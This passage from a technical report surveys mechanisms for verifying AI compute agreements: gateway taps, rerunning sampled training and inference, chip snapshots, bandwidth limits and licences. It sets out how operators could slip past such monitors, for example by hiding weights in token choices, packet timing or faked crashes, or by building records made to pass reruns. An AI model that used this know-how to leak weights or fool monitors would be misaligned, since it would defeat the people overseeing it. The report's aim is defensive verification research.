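or 1,260 petabytes (a petabyte is a million gigabytes). That would fill 45,000 hard drives of 28 terabytes. At €500 each, they would cost €22.5 million, less than 1% of the price of such a datacentre. The verifier would need another 200 petabytes if it stored a hash for every message, but only 1.3 petabytes with one hash for every 150. The estimate is deliberately pessimistic, since an operator could put several tokens in each message and compress the archive.

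The same traffic comes to 320 gigabits a second, which would fill three or four of the 100-gigabit links that datacentres commonly use. Hashing at this speed is not difficult, because twelve hashing circuits can handle about 410 gigabits a second and would occupy about 13% of a programmable chip that costs around $4,000.

Cleaning the headers is more complicated because the warden must track every open connection. The researchers' simulation, written in Python, a slow language, processed 39 megabits a second, roughly an eight-thousandth of what the site would need. But other engineers have built wardens that keep up with a 100-gigabit link, and the German stock exchange uses dozens of similar programmable devices to record the exact time of trades.

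Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months, with relatively little spent on parts. Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* estimates that parts for a site with 200,000 chips would cost $885,000, even with 100 times the expected traffic. That is about 0.01% of the estimated $9.3 billion cost of Colossus 1, which the paper uses for comparison. Guards, security testing and the facility for rerunning work would cost extra, probably far more than the device.

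### What could still get out

The chatbot's answers are the largest remaining place to hide data. A language model often has several reasonable choices for the next token, so an operator could pick "big" to send a 0 and "large" to send a 1. Rerunning the model would expose most of this hidden data. However, chips round their results, so a rerun can differ slightly from the original. A verifier that tolerates such differences also lets some hidden data through.

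Cankaya and colleagues estimate that this leaves about 0.1 bits per token, compared with a theoretical maximum of 17. A site with 200,000 chips running at full capacity could then send

200,000 × 2,000 × 0.1 = 4 × 10⁷ hidden bits a second.

At that rate, the operator could smuggle out a one-terabyte model in 2.3 days. At the site with 1,000 chips, this would take 15 months. These are worst cases, in which every chip is busy and the operator manipulates every answer. Even so, a gateway that a large operator could defeat in a few days would be of little use against secret training of a frontier model.

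It may be possible to close the leak. In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, Cankaya (2026) found that the rounding is almost always predictable. Repeated runs gave bit-for-bit identical results when the type of chip, the software and the number of requests processed together were the same. The exceptions came from certain programs for running compressed models. If operators recorded these three details, the verifier could demand an exact match, and the operator could no longer blame a suspicious token on rounding. The random seed used to choose tokens would also have to be outside the operator's control.

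The other channels are smaller. An operator could vary the number of packets it sends in each 10-millisecond window, which would carry up to 19 bits a window, or about 1,900 bits a second. Changing the order in which it sends different users' packets could carry much more. The proposed remedy is to fix both the number of packets for each connection and their order, which leaves the operator little to vary except the times at which connections open and close.

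Operators can also send hidden data by faking breakdowns. An operator who fakes a crash partway through an 8,000-token answer can encode 13 bits in the point where the answer stops. At the failure rate Meta reported for training Llama 3, a site with 200,000 chips should have about 96 breakdowns a day, enough to carry roughly 1,250 hidden bits, or one text message. The verifier could investigate any site that has more breakdowns than that.

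In the research note on network taps, Cankaya roughly estimates that a gateway with its hidden channels under control could leak 100 bits a second. At that rate, a one-terabyte model would take about 2,500 years to leak out. Nobody has tested the estimate on real datacentre traffic, and Cankaya calls this the most important unknown in deciding whether a gateway is enough by itself.

None of these measures limits what comes in. Users can type anything, so an outside accomplice could send instructions to a hidden workload in what looks like an ordinary question.

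### Secrets and privacy

Sending only hashes protects the operator's data as long as nobody can guess it. A single token is easy to guess because language models choose from a vocabulary of around 200,000 tokens. A verifier could put each of these tokens in the standard message format, hash the result, and look up each hash it received.

Longer messages are harder to guess from their hashes. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that a chip built for Bitcoin mining could test 5.2 × 10²⁰ hashes in a month. If an attacker had to consider 1,000 plausible tokens at each step, the chip could guess about seven tokens in a row in that time, so they suggest sending at least ten at a time. This margin looks too thin, because text is often very predictable. If only 20 tokens were plausible at each step, ten tokens would give 20¹⁰ ≈ 10¹³ combinations, which the same chip could test in a twentieth of a second.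 Their other suggestion, one hash for every 100 packets, is much safer. Even with 20 choices at each step, 100 tokens would give 10¹³⁰ combinations. Timestamps and other details that the verifier doesn't know would also make guessing harder.

Users have more to lose than the operator. The operator must keep every conversation for as long as the agreement requires, but some AI services promise customers that they will delete conversations immediately. If the operator deleted a conversation to keep such a promise, it could never answer a challenge to the matching hash, and the verifier could not tell the deletion from concealment. A complete archive would also be a target for hackers and court orders. The parties could shorten the retention period, but the verifier would then have less time to choose its challenges.

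Confidential computing makes the conflict worse. If a chip's protected area keeps the encryption keys hidden even from the operator, nobody can decrypt the recorded traffic. Cankaya suggests leaving the monitored links unencrypted and relying on the gateway to reveal any operator that exports users' data. This might not reassure customers who chose confidential computing because they distrust the operator.

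### Taps between the servers

A network tap is any device that copies the traffic on a link, and a verifier can place taps inside the cluster as well as at its edge. Baker and colleagues consider taps between servers, racks or individual chips. These taps would capture the gradients of a hidden training run while it was happening, whereas a tap at the gateway can only capture the results as they leave.

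The main obstacle is the volume of data. Cankaya estimates that 256 chips serving a chatbot send less than one gigabit a second to the outside world. The links that connect them to other groups of chips for training can carry more than 200,000 times as much. Baker and colleagues estimate that a single internal tap could fill a one-terabyte drive every 0.1 to 10 seconds, so the verifier would have to record random samples.

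| Position of the tap | What it sees | How much it can record | Cost as a share of the datacentre's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | Questions, answers, administrators' commands | Everything | Under 0.01% |
| Storage network | Training data, weights as servers load and save them | Everything, as hashes | 0.3–0.5% |
| Optical links between groups of chips | Gradients | Random samples | About 0.2% |
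| Optical links inside a group | Also the exchanges between chips that share one model | Random samples | Up to 1.5% |

The cost figures are Cankaya's. To keep sampling cheap, the note proposes putting a splitter on every link and using an optical switch to connect one randomly chosen link at a time to a recorder. The operator can't tell which link is being recorded. The recorder would capture perhaps 0.01% of the traffic, but even one gradient is distinctive enough for the verifier to compare with the declared training run. The operator would have to label each transfer with its job, training step and position in the model, since the numbers are hard to interpret without that information.

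Taps inside the cluster pose a greater risk to secrets than taps at the gateway. At the gateway, a hash is enough because the operator can store the original data. Inside the cluster there is too much data to store, and even a tiny difference in recalculating it would change the hash. Cankaya therefore suggests that the taps could store the sampled data itself, which might include pieces of a secret model or users' conversations. Baker and colleagues also warn that a tap might contain hidden functions for spying or sabotage. They recommend simple, open designs that every party uses, strict limits on what the devices can transmit, and letting operators dismantle a random sample. This would require a lot of inspection if every chip needed its own tap, because there could be millions of devices.

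The taps can also disrupt workloads. A splitter that diverts a tenth of the light weakens the main signal, and Cankaya expects this to cause measurably more link failures in a large cluster. Training runs are especially sensitive to such failures.

Optical taps cannot capture some traffic. Inside a rack, chips often communicate over copper cables, and tapping those would need help from the manufacturers of the switches or signal boosters. A single Google cluster can link more than 9,000 of the company's chips. According to the note, an entire frontier training run could finish inside one cluster without crossing a tap placed between clusters.

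The analysis of the samples is not ready either. According to Baker and colleagues, showing from intercepted data that a cluster ran only the code its operator declared is an unsolved problem. As of November 2026, Xia and colleagues knew of no published design that commits to a model's internal data as it moves through the network. The hardware is further along. Two groups, Ulyssean and Amodo, have built prototypes of physical taps, according to Sarbakysh and Moskvin's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (2026).

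Cankaya would start with the gateway and add the storage network next. This order makes sense on cost, and storage taps would help detect secret training because they could record a new model's weights each time the operator saved them. But if an agreement bans training itself, recording only at the gateway may reveal a violation only after the model is finished, when somebody tries to move it out of the datacentre.

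## Rerunning a sample of declared work

A hash commits an operator to its data but doesn't show that the declared program produced the data. To check that, a verifier has to rerun the program. Rerunning everything would take as many chips as the operator has, so the verifier would rerun only a small random sample.

### Snapshots and transcripts

Checking AI training this way goes back to *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023). A large model doesn't fit in one chip's memory, so each chip holds a piece of it and updates that piece at every training step. In the proposed scheme, each chip's built-in software would pause the chip at random moments, copy its piece of the weights to the operator's storage, and keep a hash of the copy where the operator cannot change it. The moments have to be random because the operator could otherwise load harmless weights just before each one.

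Meanwhile the developer keeps a transcript of the run, containing the training data in order, the settings, the random seeds, and full copies of the model saved at intervals (checkpoints). Inspectors later pick some chips at random, examine them for tampering and read out the hashes. For each hash, the developer must produce the matching weights and a transcript that leads to them. A piece of a model contains millions or billions of weights that depend on everything the model has trained on, so it should be very hard to find an innocent run that ends in the same weights.

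To test the transcript, the verifier takes one checkpoint, repeats the next few training steps with the recorded data, and compares the result with the next checkpoint. Small rounding differences build up even in an honest rerun, so the verifier accepts the segment if

‖W′ − W‖ < ε,

where W is the recorded checkpoint, W′ the rerun one, and ε a small tolerance. Shavit took this step from "proof of learning", a method that Jia and colleagues published in 2021 for showing who had trained a model.

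### Spreading a run over more chips

A chip needs to log very few snapshots; Shavit's examples assume one every ten days on average. A developer could cheat by moving its training to new chips every three days, so that most of them never log anything.

Shavit proved that this cannot lower the chance of detection. A run needs the same number of chip-days however the developer divides it, so on average it leaves the same number of snapshots. When the developer uses few chips, several snapshots land on the same chip, and the extra ones don't help the inspectors. When it uses many, the snapshots mark more chips. With f snapshots a day, a chip that works on the run for t days logs at least one with probability

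1 − e^(−f·t).

Suppose a company with 100,000 chips hides a run that needs 1,000 of them for 30 days, and inspectors then examine 230 chips at random.

| How the developer divides the run | Chips with a snapshot | Chance that the inspectors find one |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 chips for 30 days | 950 | 89% |
| 3,000 chips for 10 days | 1,900 | 99% |
| 10,000 chips for 3 days | 2,600 | 99.8% |

The developer would gain only slightly by using fewer chips for longer. If it used 100 chips for 300 days, the inspectors would have fewer chips to find, but they would come ten times, and their overall chance of detecting the run would still be about 90%. Shavit calculated that stretching a run to 100 times its length reduces the chance of detection by less than 5%.

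Large runs are easier to find because they occupy a larger share of the chips. Shavit estimates that, at a company with 100,000 H100s, about 770 inspections a year would give a 90% chance of catching a run of 10²⁵ operations, and 60 would be enough for a run of 1.3 × 10²⁶. However, a snapshot from early in a run does not prove that the run broke the limit, since the developer might have stopped before reaching it. The guarantee therefore covers only runs of at least twice the limit.

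Several companies or a whole country could also pool their chips, each contributing a share too small to notice. An international inspectorate would then have to treat all the world's chips as one stock. For a stock of 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, Shavit estimated that catching a 10²⁵-operation run would take 232,000 inspections a year, or about 230 inspectors. The International Atomic Energy Agency had 280 inspectors in 2021. The number of inspections grows in proportion to the stock, which is probably now larger than Shavit assumed. Nvidia shipped nearly 4 million datacentre GPUs in 2023 alone, according to an estimate that Baker and colleagues cite.

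### How many checks are enough

The same reasoning applies to any declared work, including a chatbot's answers. If a share p of the records is false, a random check misses the false ones with probability 1 − p. The chance that k checks find at least one is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^k.

Cankaya and colleagues give the example of 3,200 checks where 0.1% of the records are false:

1 − 0.999³²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.96.

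The total number of records doesn't appear in the formula, so 3,200 checks work as well for a trillion records as for a million. A 95% chance of finding at least one misreported record takes about 3/p checks, where p is the share of records misreported. If that share is 0.01%, it takes about 30,000 checks.

A sensitivity of 0.1% is probably enough to catch frontier training. At a site with 200,000 H100s running at 34% utilisation, 0.1% of a year's computation is about 2 × 10²⁴ operations, a fifth of the European threshold.

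But the formula counts records, and records can differ greatly in size. If the operator put all its hidden work into one false record among a million, 3,200 checks would find it only 0.3% of the time. Sampling chip-hours at random would be better, because larger jobs would be checked more often. The operator must also commit to its records before it learns which ones the verifier will check. The formula also assumes that checking a false record always exposes it. If half the false records pass, the verifier needs about twice as many checks.

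The most demanding assumption is that a record exists for everything the chips did. An operator that secretly trained on a tenth of its chips and declared nothing about them would pass all 3,200 checks. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes the usual remedy: the operator shows that its verified work leaves too few chip-hours for a violation. This is hard to show because chips recompute some results, so an honest job can use more operations than its transcript seems to need, and a dishonest operator could hide work in the difference.

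Shavit's snapshots avoid some of this difficulty because the chip logs them regardless of what the operator declares. But they cover only chips with the logging software, and Shavit would exempt some chips because there was no reliable way to tell training from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling.

### Records built to pass

A successful rerun shows that the recorded data lead from one checkpoint to the next, but not how the developer arrived at the starting checkpoint. In the crudest fraud Shavit describes, the developer claims that a checkpoint was the model's random starting point and that no training had taken place. A developer could also present one long, forbidden run as a series of short, permitted ones, each starting where the last ended, and every segment would still rerun successfully.

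Other researchers have fooled the original proof-of-learning test in subtler ways. Shavit's version also has to withstand a stronger opponent. Someone who falsely claims to have trained a model wants to spend less than training would cost, but a developer hiding a forbidden run already has the true transcript and may be willing to spend as much again on a false one.

For this reason Baker and colleagues speak of partial re-execution "with constraints", and Shavit suggests several. The developer would have to generate its starting weights from a short seed with a publicly known random number generator. Nobody could realistically find a seed that produces a trained model, so this rules out both of the frauds above. Before training, the developer would also commit to its data and settings by having the chips log a hash of them. It could not then tailor the data to a snapshot, because none would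 exist yet. Finally, verifiers could keep some of their tests secret, as nuclear inspectors do, so that a developer has to submit its transcript without knowing all the tests they will run.

Baker and colleagues also point to further tests that Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud published in 2023 as "proof of training data". One relies on the fact that a model temporarily fits the examples it has just seen unusually well. The verifier measures how well a checkpoint predicts the data that the developer says it used shortly before. If the developer never used that data, the checkpoint should not fit it unusually well. The developer also commits to the run's random seed, which leaves it less freedom to choose a convenient order for the data. In the paper's experiments, these checks caught all the attacks then known from research on proof of learning.

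None of this is provably secure. Shavit left a provably secure protocol to later research, and in 2025 Baker and colleagues still listed testing for code and data designed to fool a rerun as an open problem. Reinforcement learning is particularly hard to verify this way because the model generates much of its own training data during the run, so the developer can't commit to that data beforehand. A verifier might instead check the generated data in the same way as a chatbot's answers.

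### The same question, different answers

Rerunning a chatbot query can produce a different answer, even with the same model and random seed, because chips round numbers as they add them and the order of addition can affect the result. In arithmetic that keeps only three significant digits, (1,000 + 4) + 4 gives 1,000, because each 4 disappears in rounding, while 1,000 + (4 + 4) gives 1,010. Chips keep more digits but have the same problem, and the order in which they add numbers can depend on how many other users' requests they are processing.

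*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which a large model answered one prompt 1,000 times, always choosing its top-scoring token, and produced 80 different texts. Once one token differs, the rest of the answer can differ too.

In Karvonen and colleagues' method, the verifier feeds the question and the recorded answer through the model together, rather than generating the answer again, and checks which token the model would have chosen at each position. This needs only one forward pass for the whole text, and chips process text three to five times as fast this way as when they generate it.

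The random seed makes the check strict. Many serving systems choose a token by adding a random number to each token's score and taking the highest total. A verifier with the seed can reproduce the random numbers exactly. Here is an invented example:

| Token | Model's score | Random number from the seed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| large | 2.06 | 0.35 | 2.41 |
| big | 2.10 | 0.30 | 2.40 |
| tiny | 0.90 | 0.40 | 1.30 |

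The verifier expects "large". If the recorded answer has "big", a rounding difference of 0.01 could explain the mismatch. If it has "tiny", the gap is 1.11, which rounding is very unlikely to explain. The verifier averages these gaps over many tokens.

In tests on three models with 8 to 30 billion weights, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly. With 300 tokens, the method almost perfectly separated honest answers from those of a model secretly compressed to 4 bits per weight. Compressing just the model's working memory was harder to detect and typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. The smallest changes to the 30-billion-weight model were hard to detect when the method also had to allow for different types of chip. A completely different model should be at least as easy to detect as a compressed one, but a lightly fine-tuned copy might not be.

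In a variant, the operator sends a compact fingerprint of the model's internal calculations with the text, and the verifier compares it with its own. The verifier can then detect 4-bit compression from only two tokens. A match shows that the declared model processed the text, but not that the model wrote it, because an operator could run any text through the model and record the fingerprint. Karvonen and colleagues recommend using both methods where the stakes are high. They had not tested speculative decoding, a common technique in which a small model drafts tokens for a larger one to approve.

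### Evidence from many answers

The same check can limit theft of a model's weights. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, consider an intruder who controls a company's serving machines and hides pieces of the weights in the model's answers. The company logs every question, answer and seed, and an isolated server rechecks a random sample. For one 30-billion-weight model, the check limited the hidden information to less than 0.5% of what the tokens could otherwise carry, so a theft that would have taken about a day would take more than 200 days. The estimate of 0.1 hidden bits per token at a datacentre gateway comes from this result.

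The paper gives inconsistent false-alarm rates, below 1% in its abstract and 0.01% in its introduction. Cankaya and colleagues use the lower figure. The difference matters because a 500-token answer would contain at least one false alarm about 5% of the time at 0.01% per token, and about 99% of the time at 1%.

Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, found that 0.4% to 1.75% of tokens differed in an honest rerun on four models, and that between 41% and 87% of answers contained at least one difference. A verifier that investigated every mismatch would therefore investigate most answers on some models.

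Their monitor keeps a running total instead, much like the one for power readings. It first learns how often honest answers contain mismatches with gaps of various sizes. Suppose 10% of honest answers contain a mismatch above a certain gap. The monitor could multiply its total by 2.8 after such an answer and by 0.8 after any other. For honest traffic the multiplier again averages 1:

0.1 × 2.8 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.

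If half the answers contained such a mismatch, the total would typically pass the alarm threshold of 200 after about 13 answers. The researchers set the monitor to have at most a 1% chance of raising any false alarm, however long it runs, provided the model, software and mix of questions stay as they were during calibration.

In simulations, the monitor caught every leak by an attacker who didn't know the random seeds, after a median of 6 to 14 answers, and raised no false alarms. An alarm based on single tokens, built from Rinberg and colleagues' classifier, missed all of these leaks and flagged all the honest traffic. Attackers who knew the seeds could leak slowly without detection for at least 250 answers, especially from the two mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token. A real monitor would check far more than 250 answers, but nobody has shown that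 this would be enough to catch slow leaks.

Cankaya found that exact reproduction is usually possible, which would make much of the statistical checking unnecessary. In April 2026 the Chinese developer DeepSeek released software that gives repeatable results on a leading model, reportedly with little loss of speed. Karvonen and colleagues expect that statistical checks will still be needed for services that mix several kinds of chip and software. A treaty could require operators to record the details needed for an exact rerun, but ordinary cloud customers may have no reason to record them.

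Rinberg and colleagues assume that the company can trust its own log and checking server. But when the operator is the suspect, the verifier needs a record that the operator cannot alter, such as the hashes from a gateway.

### The cost of a check

Checking answers takes little compute. For a model with 100 billion weights, checking 3,200 answers of 500 tokens each takes about 3.2 × 10¹⁷ operations. One H100 at 34% utilisation performs that many in 16 minutes, although the model would need several chips to fit in memory.

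Training takes much more compute to check. Llama 3.1 405B needed about 975,000 steps if every batch had 16 million tokens. If Meta had saved a checkpoint every 100 steps, there would be 9,750 segments between checkpoints, and rerunning 3,200 of them would repeat a third of the training, or about 10 million chip-hours. By rerunning 1% of the training, a verifier could check 97 segments. If 3% of all segments were misreported, that sample would include at least one of them about 95% of the time.

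Saving checkpoints more often makes each check shorter. With one every 10 steps, 3,200 checks would repeat only 3.3% of the run. But a checkpoint has to include the optimizer's records as well as the weights. At 12 bytes per weight, each checkpoint takes up 4.9 terabytes, and Meta would have had to save one about every minute. The total would be roughly 470 petabytes, or 17,000 hard drives, costing about €8.5 million at the price used for the gateway's archive. Frequent saving could also slow training. Shavit thinks developers would accept an overhead of 1% much more readily than one of 20%, and suggests looking for less demanding tests that would show when a full rerun is worthwhile.

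### Where the rerun takes place

All these methods require access to the model's weights, and checking training also requires the data and code. A developer will not hand these to a regulator, let alone a rival state. Shavit proposes running the checks on a small "trusted cluster" with no outside connection and no permanent storage. The developer first gives the verifier only hashes of its transcript. Later it brings the files to the cluster, which confirms that they match the hashes, reruns the chosen segments and reports "passed" or "failed". The cluster can also test whether the run obeyed the rules, for example by measuring the finished model's abilities.

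Baker and colleagues divide control of such a cluster according to what each side fears. The verifier supplies, guards and operates the computers so that it can trust the results. The operator controls the room around them, where it blocks cables and radio signals, supervises the verifier's staff, searches people on their way out, and limits how much information they can take away.

Confidential computing, in which the chip signs a statement of what it has run, could replace some of the guards. Cankaya and colleagues refer to a design for a facility where the operator reruns challenged work using confidential computing, with controls on what leaves the building. But the technology has a poor security record. Baker and colleagues cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's versions, and add that manufacturers usually can't repair hardware flaws after a chip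 leaves the factory.

This weakness would be most expensive if every AI chip had to check itself. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Imperfect chips would be less of a problem in a rerun facility, because it needs far fewer chips and both sides can guard them. Holding a 4.9-terabyte checkpoint in memory would still take more than 60 H100s, and Shavit suggests a separate cluster for each type of chip.

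### A facility that rivals could trust

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order". It argues that code and weights could become some of a government's most sensitive secrets, comparable to the location of its nuclear weapons, and that a single leak might do more harm than the agreement did good. The report expects a facility to need new hardware or very strict security. In November 2024, it estimated that development would take two years or more.

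Cankaya and colleagues reply that the two sides don't have to trust the same chips, as long as the facility controls everything that enters and leaves its copy of the operator's equipment. If the machine receives only the declared program, model and question, and returns the recorded answer, it has presumably computed that answer. The verifier would still have to check that the program did not already contain the answer. The verifier could also emulate the operator's chips in software on processors it trusts. This would probably be slow, but the delay might be tolerable for a small sample.

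These proposals answer the part of the objection about hidden circuits. They do not remove the need to trust the building, because it holds the operator's secrets in readable form and a single overlooked cable could carry them out. The sceptics are therefore right that securing the facility is a serious project, though it is easier than securing every chip in every datacentre.

Cryptography could in principle remove the need for a facility. With a zero-knowledge proof, an operator can prove that it ran a calculation correctly without revealing the data. Karvonen and colleagues cite a system that needs 803 seconds to prove one forward pass of a 13-billion-weight model. At one pass per token, proving a 2,000-token answer would take more than 18 days, on top of about 23 days of preparation.

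A national regulator has an easier job than a treaty inspector because it can punish its own staff for leaks and companies for refusing to cooperate. Shavit compares a facility for rerunning training to the secure centres where the US Census Bureau lets researchers analyse confidential data, and suggests that companies start by publishing hashes of their training transcripts and helping to check one another's. This would test the method before rival governments had to rely on it, though it would not show that a company had declared all its runs.

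## Limits on bandwidth and on chips that hold a workload to its declared class

A rerun shows whether an operator told the truth about work it has already done. Other proposals would restrict the hardware in advance, so that chips declared for running a chatbot would be of little use for training a large model. An operator that owns its datacentre has no cloud provider that could close its account, so the restriction would have to be in the cables or the chips.

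### Fast links inside a group, slow links outside

Training gradients are so much larger than a chatbot's text that a slow link can carry the text and still slow down training. Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes how a datacentre's chips could be divided into pods of perhaps 128. Chips inside a pod would keep their normal links of 400 gigabits a second or more, but all data entering or leaving the pod would pass through a much slower link. A pod of that size can run a very large model efficiently but is too small for frontier training by itself.

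An example with round numbers shows the size of the gap. Assume that each chip produces 1,000 tokens a second and that every token leaves in its own 200-byte message, as in the earlier estimate of gateway traffic. The pod then sends

128 × 1,000 × 200 ≈ 26 million bytes a second,

or 26 megabytes. For training, assume a model with 100 billion weights, uncompressed 16-bit gradients (two bytes each), and one exchange every 10 seconds. In each direction the pod then needs

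(100 × 10⁹ × 2) / 10 = 20 billion bytes a second,

or 20 gigabytes, nearly 800 times as much. Over a link limited to 26 megabytes a second, one exchange would take 2.2 hours. A run of 100,000 steps would last about 25 years instead of 12 days.

The real gap could be much wider, because most of each 200-byte message is overhead. A token from a vocabulary of 128,000 fits into 17 bits, so the text takes only about 0.27 megabytes a second. Scher and Thiergart count tokens this way and estimate, from Meta's figures for Llama 3.1 405B, that a pod needs about 85 kilobytes a second for text and 131 gigabytes a second for gradients, a ratio of 1.5 million. They suggest an illustrative limit of one megabit (125 kilobytes) a second. The pod in the example produces text faster than theirs and would need about twice that limit. Services that handle images or video might need more still.

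Such a slow link would also make it impractical to load a model. At one megabit a second, the weights of Llama 3.1 405B would take 75 days to arrive. The proposed solution is a physical switch that occasionally opens a fast connection, perhaps once every 48 hours. Inspectors could check the switch's position, in person or by security camera, without seeing any code, weights or data. Somebody would still have to control what crosses while the connection is open, perhaps with hashes like those recorded at a gateway. Inspectors would also have to rule out hidden transmitters. Scher and Thiergart suggest enclosing each pod in a metal cage that blocks radio signals.

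In November 2024 they rated the method as highly feasible within two years, since it needs only minor changes to existing equipment. It is also easy to undo, which helps if large training runs later become safe but would also let a country that left the treaty restore its fast links. The limit would not stop chips from generating text that a developer later uses as training data.

The main objection is that training methods that need less communication weaken the limit. One response is to inspect smaller clusters as well, and to define them by memory as well as speed. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would make countries register any cluster that exceeds 16 H100s in either speed or memory (1,280 gigabytes). Nvidia's older A100 is less than a third as fast as an H100, but its larger version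 has the same 80 gigabytes of memory. A rule based on speed alone would exempt a cluster of 50 of these A100s, while the memory rule covers any cluster with more than 16.

Memory matters because chips have to hold a model while they train it. At 12 bytes per weight, the figure used earlier for a checkpoint, 1,280 gigabytes could hold about 107 billion weights, and Llama 3.1 405B would need almost four times that much memory. Registration leaves fewer useful clusters outside the rules, but it doesn't make the slow link any more effective, and it gives inspectors many more sites to visit.

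### A processor that checks the rules

A bandwidth limit can't distinguish permitted data from forbidden data of the same size. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a device, called flexHEG, that might be able to. A small "guarantee processor" would sit beside each AI chip, or each group of chips, inside a tamper-proof enclosure. It would have access to all data and instructions going to or from the AI chip, and could encrypt and sign the data and enforce a set of rules.

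The rules would depend on what the parties had agreed. The processor might let a chip communicate only with a fixed set of others, which would have much the same effect as the pods. It could save snapshots of the chip's memory, as in Shavit's scheme, or count the operations in a run spread over many chips. The verifier would receive a signed statement that the run stayed below a limit, while the operator kept its code and data private.

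How strong a chip's enclosure must be depends on whether it supports checks on past work or promises about future work. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) argues that an enclosure that shows signs of tampering is enough for checking past work, because an operator could not open large numbers of them unnoticed. A promise about future work needs more protection, because an operator willing to break the agreement openly would not care about leaving traces. The enclosure would have to disable the chip permanently before anyone could bypass the rules or extract the secret keys.

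Petrie and Aarne compare four places to put the checks:

| Where the checks run | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Built into the chip or its circuit board | Best security and access to data | Needs the manufacturer's help and cannot be added to existing chips |
| Added to existing hardware, for example in a modified network card | Outside engineers might be able to build it | Easier to separate from the chip |
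| Firmware, the low-level code that runs on the chip | Needs no new hardware | The manufacturer must sign it, and physical attacks can sometimes bypass it |
| Ordinary software on the server | Quick to introduce | Easy to modify, and only as secure as the existing hardware |

By one estimate, built-in checks would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to reach most frontier development. Manufacturers would need one to four years to change their designs, and the older chips would remain useful for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. This delay is the main argument for adding the processor to chips that datacentres already have.

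### Licences that run out

A simpler control is a licence that the operator has to keep renewing. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) describes a design in which a regulator issues each chip a licence, a short message stating how much work the chip may do, signed with a secret key. When the chip starts up or uses up its allowance, it searches its memory for an unused licence, checks that the signature is valid and the allowance is a sensible number, and adds the allowance to a meter. The chip counts its own work, perhaps in ticks of its internal clock, and stops when it reaches the total. In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025), a chip without a licence might instead continue at reduced capacity.

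Training and inference use up the same allowance, so a licence by itself cannot restrict a chip to inference. Petrie and Aarne suggest renewing the licence only if the operator provides evidence that the chip's recent work followed the rules. That evidence could come from any of the methods described so far. Without it, the chips would stop working, and nobody would need to enter the building.

The hard choice is how long each licence should last. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) recommends periods such as several days, so that a broken connection does not shut down compliant owners' chips. But 100,000 H100s at 34% utilisation would need only about eight hours to perform 10²⁴ operations, the limit above which Scher and colleagues would ban training. With a three-day licence, an operator could perform almost nine times that many operations before its chips stopped. Licences of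 a few days would work well against smuggled chips, which lose most of their value if they stop within a week, but they could not enforce a low training limit at a large site.

### What exists in 2026

The closest thing in commercial use is Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence, a tracking tool introduced in 2025 that verifies which chips a datacentre has and where they are. As described, it doesn't restrict what the chips compute. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would require some overseas cloud providers to use the tool, so that the US Commerce Department can audit them. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that it covers more than 100,000 datacentre GPUs. *How to Catch a GPU* uses a count of 20.2 million AI chips worldwide, so the tool covers about half a per cent of them.

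Congress may soon make tracking compulsory through the Chip Security Act, which would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad. In early December, Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* reported that the act was set to join the annual defence bill, which had not yet passed. An earlier version of the act, which a House committee approved by 42 votes to 0 in March, did not force companies to install location tracking or a remote off-switch, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026).

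In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, objected that the tracking requirements were "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026) relays a different account from Bill Foster, a congressman who cosponsored the bill. Foster said Nvidia's representatives had told him in technical discussions, though never in writing, that of course they could do it. Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Nvidia's decision to require Fleet Intelligence makes it hard to argue that tracking is infeasible. However, finding a chip is much easier than controlling its workload.

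Some of the parts for stronger controls already exist. H100s contain counters for operations and data transfers, and many devices will only run firmware that their manufacturer has signed. But in April 2026 Ansari still classed secure metering inside the chip as needing research and development, and cited a finding that no working prototypes existed. Petrie and Aarne had wanted flexHEG ready for large-scale use by 2027, which now looks unrealistic for anything built into the chip. Ansari cites estimates from studies that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years for development, and that it would then take another four years before enough of the new chips were in use.

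Ansari compares three designs for a secure meter. Adapting the existing counters would be cheapest but least secure, because engineers designed them for finding faults and the chip's firmware can access them. The guarantee processor is easier to protect but creates a single point of failure, and nobody has published how much it would slow the chip. The third design scatters thousands of off-switches across the chip, each of which can block part of the circuitry. Each switch needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would use at most 0.5% of an H100's 80 billion. An attacker would have to defeat many of them, but no single enclosure protects them all. Ansari suggests adapted counters for domestic rules, where companies mostly cooperate, and guarantee processors where the stakes are higher.

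### Lost keys, higher costs and the power to switch chips off

Every licensing scheme depends on the secret keys that sign the licences. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* considers what would happen if these keys were destroyed or stolen. If all copies were lost, every chip would stop permanently once its last licence ran out. A thief could issue unlimited licences and make the control worthless. The paper recommends keeping encrypted backups in several countries, using different keys for different batches of chips, and requiring several independent parties to sign together. If the network failed, licences could travel by satellite link or by hand.

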